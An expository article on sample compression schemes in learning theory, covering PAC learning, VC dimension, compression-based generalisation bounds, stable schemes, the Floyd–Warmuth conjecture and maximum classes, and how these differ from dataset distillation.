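# Sample compression schemes in learning theory, and how they differ from synthetic datasets

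## Learning from labelled examples, and two ways to summarise them

A sample compression scheme replaces a set of labelled training examples with a few of those examples. A fixed procedure must then use those few to build a prediction rule that correctly labels every example in the original set, including the discarded ones. Littlestone and Warmuth (1986) introduced the idea in *Relating Data Compression and Learnability* and proved that a rule built this way is also likely to be accurate on new data. Learning theorists have since studied which learning problems admit such a scheme and how few examples it can keep. Dataset distillation, a newer practice, also replaces a large training set with a small one, but it creates the small set by optimisation, so the points in it need not occur in the original data.

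Sample compression reduces the set of examples from which a rule comes. It differs from file compression because, as Floyd and Warmuth (1995) point out in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, nobody can recover the discarded examples from the summary, only the label of a discarded point when given that point again. It also differs from methods that shrink a trained model, such as pruning a neural network.

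### Concepts, samples and error

The domain X is the set of things that might need a label. A concept is a function that labels each point of X with 0 or 1, and a concept class C is a set of such functions. The class represents what the learner assumes in advance about the pattern it is looking for.

The simplest useful class consists of thresholds on the real line, where the threshold at a labels a point 1 if it lies below a and 0 otherwise. A second class consists of rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes, where each rectangle labels the points inside it 1 and the points outside it 0. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, illustrate this class with the concept of a man of "medium build", which they take to mean a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5 feet 4 inches and 6 feet. These two ranges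 form a rectangle on a chart of weight against height. The learner sees some men's measurements, each labelled yes or no, and has to guess where the rectangle's sides are.

A labelled sample is a finite list of points with their labels. It is realizable if at least one concept in the class gets every label right. With thresholds, a sample that labels 2 with a 1, 5 with a 0 and 7 with a 1 is not realizable, because a threshold changes label at most once along the number line. The basic theory assumes realizability, although real data often fail this condition. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of two papayas with the same colour and softness, only one of which tastes good.

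A rule can fit the sample just by storing its labels and answering 0 everywhere else, so we judge rules by their true error. Suppose that the training points come independently from some unknown probability distribution D on the domain, and that future points will come from D too. The true error of a rule is the probability that it disagrees with the target concept on a new point from D.

### Probably approximately correct learning

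Leslie Valiant proposed the standard definition of successful learning in 1984. A class C is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if there is a learning algorithm and a sample size m(ε, δ) such that, for every target concept in C and every distribution D, the algorithm, given m(ε, δ) examples, returns a rule with true error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size may depend on ε and δ but not on D or the target, which the learner knows only through the examples.

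Both allowances are necessary. We need δ because a random sample may, by bad luck, consist of one point repeated, and ε because even a representative sample is finite and misses some fine detail of D.

Thresholds are PAC learnable. Let t be the true threshold, and let the learner return any threshold that fits the sample. The learner's threshold must fall between the largest point labelled 1 and the smallest point labelled 0. Let two intervals, one just below t and one just above it, each have probability ε under D. If the sample has a point in each interval, the learner's threshold lies inside one of them. Every point it mislabels then lies between it and t, so its error is at most ε. The probability that m independent draws all miss a given interval is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With two intervals, the chance of failure is at most 2e^(−εm), which is at most δ when m is at least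 ln(2/δ)/ε. For 5% error and 99% confidence, 106 examples are enough, whatever the distribution.

The same argument works for rectangles, with four sides in place of two. Blumer and colleagues use a learner that returns the smallest rectangle around the positive examples, which always lies inside the true one. Along each inner side of the true rectangle, they mark a strip of probability ε/4. If the sample includes a point in each strip, the error is at most ε, and (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough for this to happen with probability at least 1 − δ. For the same 5% error and 99% confidence, that is 480 examples.

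### The VC dimension

Both proofs rely on the geometry of a particular class. A general theory needs a measure of how rich a class is, and counting the concepts in it works only when the class C is finite. In that case, each concept with true error above ε has a chance of at most e^(−εm) of fitting all m examples in the sample. The chance that any such concept fits is therefore at most |C|e^(−εm), so ln(|C|/δ)/ε examples are enough to keep it at or below δ. There are infinitely many thresholds, so this bound gives no guarantee for them.

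The solution is to count labelings of the sample instead of concepts. On m distinct points of the line, thresholds can produce only m + 1 different labelings, one for each place where the switch from 1 to 0 can occur. Thresholds that differ in other ways give these points the same labels.

A class shatters a set of k points if it can produce all 2^k labelings of them. The VC dimension of the class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis and usually written d, is the size of the largest set it shatters. If it shatters arbitrarily large sets, the dimension is infinite.

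Thresholds have d = 1. A single point can get either label, but no threshold gives the left of two points a 0 and the right one a 1. Rectangles have d = 4. If four points form a diamond, with one each at the top, bottom, left and right, then for any selection of them, some rectangle contains the selected points and no others. Rectangles cannot produce every labelling of five points. Any rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point also contains the remaining point, so it cannot label that point 0 and the others 1.

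In these cases d equals the number of parameters (one for a threshold, four for a rectangle), but this is not always so. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class of rounded sine waves whose only parameter is the frequency and whose VC dimension is infinite.

A finite VC dimension puts a severe limit on labelings. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, a class of VC dimension d gives m points at most

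C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (m + 1)^d

labelings, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. Rectangles can therefore label 100 points in at most 4,087,976 ways, out of about 10^30 conceivable ones. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, rely on the bound (m + 1)^d in their proof about compression, forty years after the question first came up.

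Induction on the number of points proves a slightly stronger result than the lemma, that the number of ways the class can label a set of points is at most the number of subsets of those points that the class shatters, counting the empty set. No shattered subset has more than d members, so the number of labelings is at most the sum above.

We set one point p aside. Each labelling of the other points extends to p in one way or in both ways, so the total number of labelings equals the number of labellings of the other points plus the number that extend both ways. By induction, the first number is at most the number of shattered subsets without p. For the second, we consider only pairs of concepts that agree on all the other points and differ at p. If the concepts in these pairs shatter a subset B of the other points, then the class shatters B together with p, because each labelling of B occurs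 with both labels of p. So, again by induction, the second number is at most the number of shattered subsets that contain p. Adding the two bounds gives the claim.

### Finite dimension and learnability

For binary labels, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Blumer and colleagues proved this in 1989, building on work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and the result is now called the fundamental theorem of statistical learning.

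To prove one direction, suppose the dimension is infinite. Then for any sample size m, the class shatters some set of 2m points. Let D be the uniform distribution on that set. A sample of m points leaves at least half of the set unseen, and every labeling of the unseen points is still possible, so the learner can do no better than guess at random on them. For some target in the class, its error will be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

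The proof of the other direction uses the lemma. Suppose that some concept fits all m training points but has true error above ε. On a second, imaginary sample of m points, it would probably make at least εm/2 mistakes. If we pool the two samples and split them again at random into two halves, then for any one labeling of the 2m points with that many mistakes, the chance that every mistake lands in the second half is at most 2^(−εm/2). By the lemma, the class produces at most (2m + 1)^d labelings of the pool, so the chance that this happens for any of them is at most (2m + 1)^d · 2^(−εm/2), which tends to zero as m grows. A large enough sample therefore rules out such a concept with high probability.

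Blumer and colleagues used this argument to derive an explicit sample size, the larger of (4/ε) log(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log(13/ε), with logarithms to base 2. Any learner that returns a concept from C consistent with that many examples succeeds. For thresholds at 5% error and 99% confidence, the formula gives 1,284 examples, compared with 106 from the direct proof, because the bound has to cover every class at once. Its dependence on d is about right, since every learner needs at least some constant times (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

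The proof assigns a probability to the event that *some* concept in the class does badly on the second sample, but for an uncountable class that event may have no well-defined probability. Blumer and colleagues therefore assume that the class is "well-behaved". Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, shows that a weaker condition is enough in the realizable case, one that thresholds and rectangles meet. Some condition is still needed. Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026), in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, build a class with d = 1 and a learner that always fits its sample, yet for one target and one distribution no sample size makes the learner reliable. The class consists of the empty set, the whole interval, and a chain of ever larger sets, each of probability zero. When the target is the whole interval, the learner can keep answering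 with one of the probability-zero sets. The example shows only that not every consistent learner works, since a different one might still succeed on the same class. Work on compression mostly avoids the problem. Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, for instance, restrict themselves to finite or countable domains.

### One sample, two summaries

Suppose seven points lie on a line. The points 1.2, 2.5, 3.1 and 4.0 have the label 1, and 6.0, 7.3 and 9.8 have the label 0. Someone knows that the target is a threshold but has not seen the data. What is the least we could tell them so that they could label all seven points correctly?

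One answer is to keep the two examples on either side of the change, 4.0 with label 1 and 6.0 with label 0. The recipient puts a threshold halfway between them, at 5.0, and recovers all seven labels. This is a subset summary, because everything in it comes from the training sample. Another answer is to send a single new point, 5.0 with label 0, having agreed that the threshold goes exactly at that point. This also recovers all seven labels, but 5.0 is not in the sample. It is therefore a synthetic summary, a set of labelled points that need not occur in the sample.

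Examples labelled by a rectangle can be summarised in the same two ways. Floyd and Warmuth keep at most four positive examples, the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest, and rebuild the smallest rectangle around them. Two invented points at opposite corners of that rectangle would specify it just as well.

Practical machine learning summarises training data in both ways, using coresets and distilled datasets. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (Mittal, Mehra and Kimball, 2026) defines a coreset as a small subset of the training data, chosen so that a model trained on it has nearly the same expected loss on new data as a model trained on everything. It defines a distilled dataset with the same objective and size limit, but without the requirement to be a subset. This objective is looser than that of sample compression, because the trained model doesn't have to get every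 original label right. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the two by noting that each coreset point corresponds to one original example, while a distilled point is a learned prototype that summarises many.

In the threshold example, both summaries lead to the same rule, with its threshold at 5.0, and so to the same true error. Because thresholds are a simple class, the proof for consistent learners covers that rule however the recipient found it. But the summaries have different guarantees. Littlestone and Warmuth's theorem uses the small size of a subset summary to bound the true error, without needing the VC dimension. Because of how its proof works, the theorem gives no such bound for the invented point, even though it is one point rather than two.

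## 1986: Littlestone and Warmuth's definition, and why compression implies generalisation

Littlestone and Warmuth noticed that many learning algorithms for geometric concepts base their final rule on a few of the training examples. Until then, showing that such an algorithm learns meant proving that it always finds a rule that fits the sample, and then working out the VC dimension of the class from which it picks that rule. Their June 1986 manuscript showed that the VC dimension isn't needed for these algorithms, because the number of examples that determine the rule is enough to bound its error.

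### The definition

In their manuscript, Littlestone and Warmuth define a data compression scheme with kernel size k for a concept class C as a pair of maps, κ and ρ. The map κ takes any realizable sample of at least k examples and selects exactly k of them, in their original order. These k examples are the sample's kernel. The map ρ takes a kernel and a point of the domain, and returns 0 or 1. Given any sample's kernel and any point in that sample, ρ must return the point's correct label.

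The definition allows the choice of kernel to depend on the whole sample, including the labels, and the resulting rule need not belong to C. The points in the kernel may be real numbers of unlimited precision, because size is measured in examples, not digits. But ρ must be the same for all samples, so the rule can depend on a particular sample only through the kernel.

Sometimes the kernel is not quite enough. Suppose that the concepts are unions of two rectangles. Eight examples, four for each rectangle, fix the union, but ρ cannot tell which examples belong to which rectangle. Littlestone and Warmuth therefore let κ also send one element of a finite set Q. In this example they use Q to specify an ordering of the eight points, with the first four for one rectangle and the last four for the other. There are 8! = 40,320 orderings, so this takes 16 bits. (One bit per example, naming its rectangle,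 would also work and takes only 8.)

Current papers use slightly different terms. In the notation of Cai and colleagues, a compressor κ maps a realizable sample S to a pair (T, σ), where T is an unordered set of at most k examples from S and σ is a string of at most b bits of side information. A reconstructor ρ maps (T, σ) to a rule that labels every example in S correctly. The same k and b must hold for all realizable samples, however large. We take σ to have exactly b bits, which simplifies the counting below.

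### Three learners that compress

The rectangle scheme from the previous section keeps the four extreme positive examples, or fewer if one is extreme in two directions, and rebuilds the smallest rectangle that contains them. Every positive example lies between these extremes, so it falls inside the rebuilt rectangle. The rebuilt rectangle lies within the true one, so it excludes every negative example. If the sample has no positive examples, the compressor keeps nothing and the reconstructor labels every point 0.

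The "medium build" concept from earlier covers weights from 150 to 185 pounds and heights from 64 to 72 inches. Suppose the positive examples are men of 155 pounds and 68 inches, 182 and 67, 170 and 71, 165 and 65, 168 and 69, and 175 and 66. The compressor keeps the first four, and the rebuilt rectangle runs from 155 to 182 pounds and from 65 to 71 inches. It also contains the other two men. A new man of 184 pounds and 68 inches has a medium build, but the rule labels him 0. The theorem below limits how often such errors happen.

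A support vector machine (SVM) divides n-dimensional space with a hyperplane and gives each side its own label. When many hyperplanes fit the sample, the SVM picks the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest example. At most n + 1 of the examples closest to the hyperplane are always enough to determine it. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) traces this fact to a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis. The compressor runs the SVM and keeps those examples. The reconstructor runs the SVM on them alone and gets the same hyperplane. In the plane this takes at most three examples, and three is also the VC dimension of half-planes, but Littlestone and Warmuth mention another algorithm for half-planes that needs only two.

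The perceptron, an older linear learner, compresses for a different reason. With the labels written as +1 and −1, it predicts the sign of w·x + β, where the vector w and the number β both start at zero. It goes through the sample repeatedly in the same order. When it gets an example (x, y) wrong, it adds yx to w and y to β; otherwise it changes nothing. It stops after a full pass without mistakes. The compressor keeps every example on which the perceptron ever made a mistake. If the reconstructor runs the perceptron on these examples in the same order, it makes exactly the same updates, because the missing examples never caused one.

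If every point lies within distance r of the origin and some hyperplane separates the labels with margin γ, this scheme keeps at most (r² + 1)/γ² examples, because the perceptron makes at most that many mistakes. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) starts from this mistake bound, which dates from 1963. With r = 1 and γ = 0.1, the compressor keeps at most 200 examples, even if each point has a million coordinates. But the bound grows without limit as the margin shrinks, so the scheme has bounded size only for data with a guaranteed margin.

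Floyd and Warmuth generalise the idea to any learner that processes examples one at a time, changes its rule only after a mistake, and makes at most k mistakes on any realizable sequence. Such a learner gives a scheme of size k. Every finite class C therefore has a scheme of size at most log₂|C|. The learner predicts by majority vote among the concepts that correctly label every example it has got wrong so far, so each new mistake rules out at least half of the remaining concepts. For a class of a million concepts, the scheme keeps at most 19 examples.

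### Why compression implies generalisation

Suppose that m examples come independently from a distribution D, with labels from some concept in C. For a scheme with at most k retained examples and b bits, the probability that the reconstructed rule has true error above ε is at most

2^b · [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] · (1 − ε)^(m−k),

where C(m, i) is again the number of ways to choose i items out of m. The manuscript proves this for kernels of exactly k examples, where the sum has only its last term, and Floyd and Warmuth extend it to at most k.

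The rule fits all m examples. A rule fixed in advance with error above ε would do that with probability below (1 − ε)^m, but this rule depends on the sample, since the compressor uses the entire sample to choose what to keep. The proof therefore covers every choice the compressor might have made.

Before drawing the sample, we fix a set of at most k positions, say the 3rd, 17th, 40th and 112th, and a string of b bits. Once the sample is drawn, we give the reconstructor the examples in those positions and the b bits, whether or not the compressor would have picked them. The reconstructor produces a rule, possibly a terrible one, that depends only on the examples in those positions.

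Suppose we know those examples but have not yet looked at the others. The rule is then fixed, and the remaining examples, at least m − k of them, are still independent draws from D. If the rule has error above ε, it agrees with each remaining example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k).

The compressor chooses one of these combinations of positions and bits, and by the definition of a scheme, the resulting rule fits the entire sample. So if that rule has error above ε, at least one combination gives a rule with error above ε that fits all the examples outside its positions. The probability of this is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate combinations. There are C(m, 0) + … + C(m, k) sets of positions and 2^b bit strings, which gives the bound.

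The proof requires the retained examples to come from the sample, so that we can identify them by their positions. There are finitely many sets of positions, so we can list all possible summaries in advance even if the domain is infinite. Once we fix a set of positions, at least m − k examples have no influence on the rule and can be used to test it. An invented point may depend on all m examples at once, so the argument does not cover it.

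To turn the bound into an error guarantee, let N be the number of combinations. Since (1 − ε)^(m−k) is at most e^(−ε(m−k)), the true error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

For rectangles with m = 10,000, k = 4, b = 0 and δ = 0.01, there are about 4.17 × 10^14 sets of positions, so ln N is 33.7. Adding ln 100 = 4.6 and dividing by 9,996 gives 0.0038. With 99% confidence, the rebuilt rectangle therefore mislabels at most about 0.4% of new points. For the same sample, the general VC formula of Blumer and colleagues, with d = 4, gives a bound of about 2.8%, and the proof made specially for rectangles gives 0.24%. The earlier target of 5% error with 99% confidence requires 520 examples under the compression bound, 5,135 under the VC formula and 480 under the special proof. The compression bound is close to the special one, even though its proof uses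 no geometry beyond the scheme itself.

In this calculation, each retained example adds about 8.4 to ln N, roughly the same as 12 bits of side information. ln N grows slowly with the sample size m, since it is at most k ln(em/k) + b ln 2.

### Sending bits and no examples

If k = 0, the compressor sends b bits and nothing else. The theorem then bounds the true error by

(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the description-length bound, or Occam bound, after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. A rule that fits the data and has a short description is likely to be accurate, provided that the code for describing rules was in place before the data. It is really the bound for finite classes again, because b bits can describe at most 2^b rules.

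Littlestone and Warmuth compare the two kinds of summary on intervals [0, c], where only the endpoint c is unknown. If the numbers in the domain have a fixed number of binary digits, the compressor can send c itself. With 64 digits, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the Occam bound is 0.49%. The compressor can instead keep only the largest positive example, and the reconstructor labels everything up to that point 1. The bound is then 0.14% for any number of digits, including unlimited precision, where the Occam bound gives no guarantee. But for a class that can be described in fewer than 13 bits, sending the description takes less space than identifying even one of the 10,000 examples.

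### Schemes that leave some training errors

In practice, fitting every label may be impossible or too slow. The manuscript also handles schemes that get at most l sample points wrong. The proof tests the rule only on examples outside the kernel, so the rule need not label the kernel correctly. We can therefore add the l mislabelled examples to the kernel and use side information to mark which k examples are the original ones. The probability of an error above ε is then at most C(k + l, k) · C(m, k + l) · (1 − ε)^(m−k−l).

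The bound works well if l, the number of mistakes, is small. With four retained examples and 10 mistakes in a sample of 10,000, the bound is 1.15% at 99% confidence. With 1,000 mistakes, a training error of 10%, it is about 31%, which is far too pessimistic.

For larger numbers of mistakes it is better to change the test. Fix the positions and the bits as before, so that the rule is independent of the other m − k examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, the rule's true error exceeds its error rate on those examples by more than t with probability at most e^(−2(m−k)t²). Summing over the N combinations as before, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ the true error exceeds the observed one by at most

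√[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2(m − k))].

For the rectangle numbers this is 4.4 percentage points, so a training error of 10% guarantees a true error of at most about 14.4%. Because of the square root, halving this gap takes about four times as much data, whereas halving the bound without training errors takes roughly twice as much.

David, Moran and Yehudayoff (2016), in *On statistical learning via the lens of compression*, state one bound that covers both situations. It applies to what they call a selection scheme, a compressor and reconstructor that need not get the labels right. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error and the training error L of such a scheme differ by less than √(εL) + ε, where ε = 50 · (k log(m/k) + log(1/δ))/m and k now counts examples and bits together. When L is zero, only the second term remains, and when L is large, the square root dominates. The constant 50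 makes the bound too loose for samples like the ones above, where ε would be nearly 20%.

The logarithm in these bounds cannot be removed in general. *A New Lower Bound for Agnostic Learning with Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2018) shows that when no rule fits the data perfectly, the worst-case gap for schemes of size k is at least of order √(k log(m/k)/m). For classes of VC dimension k, the corresponding rate is √(k/m). The construction numbers the points of the domain, and the reconstructor uses the binary digits of a retained point's number as a list of labels. Choosing one point out of m/k therefore conveys about log₂(m/k) bits beyond what the example itself shows about the pattern. Floyd and Warmuth had already pointed out that some schemes need the logarithm even when a rule fits every label.

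### Stable schemes and the SVM bound

A scheme is stable if deleting examples that the compressor did not keep never changes the reconstructed rule. The rectangle scheme is stable because these deletions leave the four extremes, and therefore the rectangle, unchanged, so it does not encode extra information in its choice of examples. The SVM is stable because the deleted examples were not needed to determine the hyperplane, and the perceptron is stable because the deleted examples never caused an update.

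A short argument, also from Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 book, bounds the average error of a stable scheme. We draw m + 1 examples, set one aside at random, and train on the other m. If the scheme would not have kept that example from the full set of m + 1, removing it does not change the rule, so the rule labels it correctly. A mistake is possible only if the example is one of the k that the scheme would have kept, which has probability at most k/(m + 1). For rectangles and 10,000 examples, the expected error is at most 0.04%.

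An average does not rule out an occasional very bad result, and the matching guarantee with high probability took until 2020. Bousquet and colleagues proved it by making the union bound much smaller. Divide the m positions into 2k blocks of nearly equal size. The k retained examples fall in at most k of the blocks, so some union of k blocks contains them all. By stability, running the scheme on that half of the data gives the same rule as running it on everything. The rule also fits the other half, which it has never used. So it is enough to consider every union of k blocks, and there are only C(2k, k) of these, fewer than 4^k, however large m is. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error is less than

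(2/(m − 2k)) · (k ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

The bound no longer contains the logarithm of m. For rectangles, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight blocks of 1,250 examples, instead of 4.17 × 10^14 sets of positions. The formula gives 0.20%, half the general bound, even though the test uses only half of the sample. Using the exact count of 70 instead of 4^4 = 256 lowers the figure to 0.18%, below the 0.24% from the proof specific to rectangles.

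The SVM in n dimensions is a stable scheme of size n + 1, so the bound applies with k = n + 1. For 10 dimensions, 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, it guarantees an error below 0.40%, compared with 0.88% from the general theorem. The SVM needs on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/ε examples, and no learner can beat this by more than a constant factor. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had in effect asked in 1974 whether the SVM achieves this rate. The version for expected error dates from 1966, according to a note by Chervonenkis that Bousquet and colleagues cite.

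Hanneke and Kontorovich extended the method to schemes whose size is known only after training. If a perceptron makes mistakes on 50 different examples out of 10,000 before it fits them all, their bound guarantees a true error of at most 1.7% with 99% confidence, without assuming anything about the margin beforehand. When there is a margin γ and the points lie within distance r of the origin, they show that the error of both the perceptron and the SVM is at most a constant times (r²/γ² + log(1/δ))/m. This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, and its rate is the best possible up to the constant.

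They also removed the logarithm for stable schemes that leave training errors, but the resulting bound is tighter only when the sample is at least tens of thousands of times larger than k. For four retained examples out of 10,000, their formula bounds the gap at 6.8 percentage points, compared with 4.4 from the simple argument with Hoeffding's inequality.

### The question left open

A class with a compression scheme of bounded size is PAC learnable, so its VC dimension is finite. Littlestone and Warmuth did not know whether every class of finite VC dimension has such a scheme. A compressor can trivially keep the whole sample, so the difficulty is finding one limit that works for samples of every size. Learning doesn't require such a limit. Their manuscript shows that the guarantee still holds if the kernel grows with the sample size m, as long as it grows no faster than m^α for some α below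 1.

Littlestone and Warmuth end the manuscript by asking whether some classes of finite VC dimension d have no scheme with a bounded kernel and bounded additional information. Floyd and Warmuth later made the question more precise, conjecturing that a size of O(d) is always enough.

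## From 1989: Floyd and Warmuth's conjecture and the classes that compress to their VC dimension

Rectangles have VC dimension 4, and the rectangle scheme keeps at most four examples. More generally, any intersection-closed class of VC dimension d has a scheme that keeps at most d examples, a bound that Floyd and Warmuth take from earlier work by Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth. A class is intersection-closed if the intersection of any of its concepts, seen as sets of positive points, is also a concept. The compressor keeps a minimal set of positive examples such that every concept containing the set contains all the positive examples. The reconstructor returns the smallest concept containing that set. The class shatters the set, because the smallest concept containing any subset of it excludes the set's other points. If it included one of them, that point would have been redundant, and the set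 would not be minimal. The set therefore has at most d points.

In 1989 Sally Floyd found that maximum classes also compress to their VC dimension. In a 1995 paper, she and Manfred Warmuth asked whether all other classes compress about as well.

### Maximum and maximal classes

A class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most C(m, 0) + … + C(m, d) ways, by the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma. A class is maximum if it reaches this limit on every finite set of points. Thresholds are maximum, since they give m points m + 1 labellings, the limit for d = 1. Unions of at most n intervals on the line, with d = 2n, are also maximum, as is the class of all sets of at most d points. Rectangles are not maximum, because if five points lie on a horizontal line, a rectangle can pick out only a run of neighbouring points. This gives 16 labellings, while the limit for d = 4 is 31.

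A class is maximal if adding any further concept would raise its VC dimension. On a finite domain every maximum class is maximal, because it already has as many concepts as its VC dimension allows, but a maximal class can have far fewer. One example is the class on five points around a circle that contains every labelling that reads 1, 0, 0, 1 on some four neighbouring points. The fifth point can take either label, so there are ten concepts. This class is maximal and has VC dimension 2, yet the limit for d = 2 on five points is 16. Pálvölgyi and Tardos (2018) say in *Unlabeled Compression Schemes Exceeding the VC-dimension* that it is known as Warmuth's example, and they found a further use for it, described below.

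Floyd and Warmuth tested how common such classes are by adding randomly chosen labellings to a class until any further addition would have raised its VC dimension. For VC dimension 2, the share of the resulting classes that were maximum fell sharply as the domain grew from four points to ten. For VC dimension 3, on six or eight points, none of the 100 classes was maximum. Still, they knew of no natural class that is maximal but not maximum.

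### A scheme of size d for maximum classes

For any maximum class of VC dimension d on a finite domain and any set A of d points in that domain, exactly one labelling of the remaining points is compatible with all 2^d labellings of A.

To see why, we set aside one point x of A. By the proof of the lemma, the number of concepts equals the number of labellings of the other points plus the number of those labellings that extend to x both ways. The first number is at most the limit for dimension d, and the second is at most the limit for dimension d − 1. These limits add up to the number of concepts, so both numbers must equal their limits. The labellings that extend both ways therefore form a maximum class of dimension d − 1. Repeating this for each point of A reduces the dimension to 0, where a maximum class has exactly one member.

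The reconstructor receives A with its labels. It keeps those labels and gives every other point its label in the unique compatible labelling. It can do this for each new point x separately. On the d + 1 points made up of A and x, the class produces every labelling except one, and the reconstructor gives x the opposite of its label in the missing labelling. The labels of the points outside A therefore depend on which points are in A, but not on A's labels.

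The compressor has to find a set A whose rule fits the sample. It considers only the sample points, on which the class is still maximum, and induction shows that a suitable A exists. The induction sets aside one sample point x. If the class allows only one label for x given the labels of the other points, any A that works for those points also labels x correctly, because the rebuilt labelling belongs to the class. If the class allows both labels for x, the labels of the other points belong to the two-way class of dimension d − 1. In that class d − 1 points are enough, and the compressor adds x to them. The induction stops when only d points are left, which the compressor keeps, or when the dimension is 0 and it needs none.

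The class of sets of at most d points is an example. Let d = 3. On any four points, the class lacks only the labelling 1, 1, 1, 1. Suppose a sample of 1,000 points has three positive examples. The compressor keeps those three, and the reconstructor labels every other point 0. If the sample has only two positive examples, the compressor keeps both and adds any negative example, with its label, as the third.

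For thresholds, the missing labelling of two points is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. If we keep a single point, we therefore label everything to its left 1 and everything to its right 0. The seven-point sample from the first section can be compressed to one example, 4.0 with label 1, instead of the two we kept there.

### How small a scheme can be

Each summary leads to one rule, so two different labellings of the same points need different summaries. This gives lower bounds by counting.

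A maximum class of VC dimension d has on the order of m^d labellings of m points, but there are only on the order of m^(d−1) ways to choose and label at most d − 1 of them. With d = 2 and eight points, the class has 37 labellings, and there are 17 summaries with at most one example. Floyd and Warmuth show that once the sample has d² · 2^(d−1) points, there are always too few summaries of fewer than d examples to give each labelling its own. A maximum class on an infinite domain therefore needs at least d examples, so their scheme has the optimal size.

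Any class of VC dimension d shatters some set of d points, which therefore has 2^d labellings. If a summary consists of at most d/5 of these points with their labels, there are at most (10e)^(d/5), or about 1.94^d, possible summaries, too few to give each labelling a different one. With d = 10, there are 1,024 labellings and 201 summaries of at most two examples. Replacing some of these examples with side information doesn't help, because in this range one more bit doubles the number of summaries and one more example more than doubles it.

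So every class needs more than d/5 examples, but some need fewer than d. Half-planes, for instance, have VC dimension 3 and a scheme of size 2. A smaller class with this property consists of all four labellings of two points, a and b. It has VC dimension 2, but one labelled example is enough, because the label gives one bit and the choice of which point to send gives a second. The compressor and the reconstructor can agree that "a is 1" means both points are 1, "a is 0" means both are 0, "b is 1" means a is 0 and b is 1, and "b is 0" means a is 1 and b is 0.

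### The conjecture

The sample compression conjecture states that there is a constant K such that every class of VC dimension d ≥ 1 has a scheme of size at most Kd. Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues (2024) state it in this O(d) form in *Dual VC Dimension Obstructs Sample Compression by Embeddings*. A stronger version requires K = 1, so that d examples always suffice. Floyd and Warmuth raise both possibilities in the same sentence, and Pálvölgyi and Tardos credit them with the stronger one. One small class could refute the stronger version, whereas refuting the O(d) version would take a sequence of classes whose smallest schemes grow faster than any multiple of d.

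In 2003 Warmuth offered $600 for a proof of the O(d) form of the conjecture. According to Chernikov's *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2026), it was still open in November 2026. Moran and Yehudayoff proved a bound exponential in d in 2015, and Cai and colleagues proved a near-quadratic bound in 2026.

### Growing summaries and infinite domains

In 1995 the best result for arbitrary classes came from boosting, a method of combining many weak rules into an accurate one. Freund, and separately Helmbold and Warmuth, used it to compress a sample of size m to O(d log m) examples. The compressor gives each sample point a weight, then picks O(d) examples from which a learner produces a rule that does clearly better than guessing on the weighted sample. It raises the weights of the points this rule got wrong and repeats. The bound on the error rate of the rules' majority vote shrinks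 by a constant factor each round, so after O(log m) rounds it is below 1/m and the vote gets every label right.

The compressor sends all the examples it picked, with O(log log m) bits for each to identify its round. The reconstructor runs the learner on each round's examples and takes the vote. Going from a thousand examples to a million roughly doubles the number retained. This growth is slow enough for Littlestone and Warmuth's theorem to give an error guarantee, but the summary has no fixed maximum size.

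Ben-David and Litman proved in 1998 that if a class has a scheme of a given size on every finite set of points, it also has one of that size on its whole domain, even if the domain is infinite. One proof uses the compactness theorem of logic, by which an infinite list of conditions can hold together if every finite part of it can. For each possible summary and each point, the reconstructor must choose 0 or 1. Each realizable sample imposes the condition that at least one summary taken from it leads to the right labels on all its points. Each condition involves only finitely many choices. Any finite collection of samples covers finitely many points, and a scheme for those points meets all the corresponding conditions. By compactness, some set of choices therefore meets every condition.

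Moran and Warmuth (2015) point out in *Labeled compression schemes for extremal classes* that the theorem proves a scheme exists but gives no way of finding it. The theorem is still useful in proofs. Cai and colleagues, for example, use it to assume that the class is finite.

### Extremal classes

On a finite domain, any class can be made maximal by adding concepts without raising its VC dimension, and a scheme for a larger class also works for every class inside it. A proof for maximal classes would therefore prove the conjecture. Most maximal classes in the random experiment were not maximum, so one way forward is to extend the scheme for maximum classes to a wider family.

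The proof of the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma showed that the number of concepts in a class on a finite domain is at most the number of sets it shatters, counting the empty set. The class is extremal, or ample, if the two numbers are equal. A maximum class of VC dimension d is an extremal class that shatters every set of at most d points.

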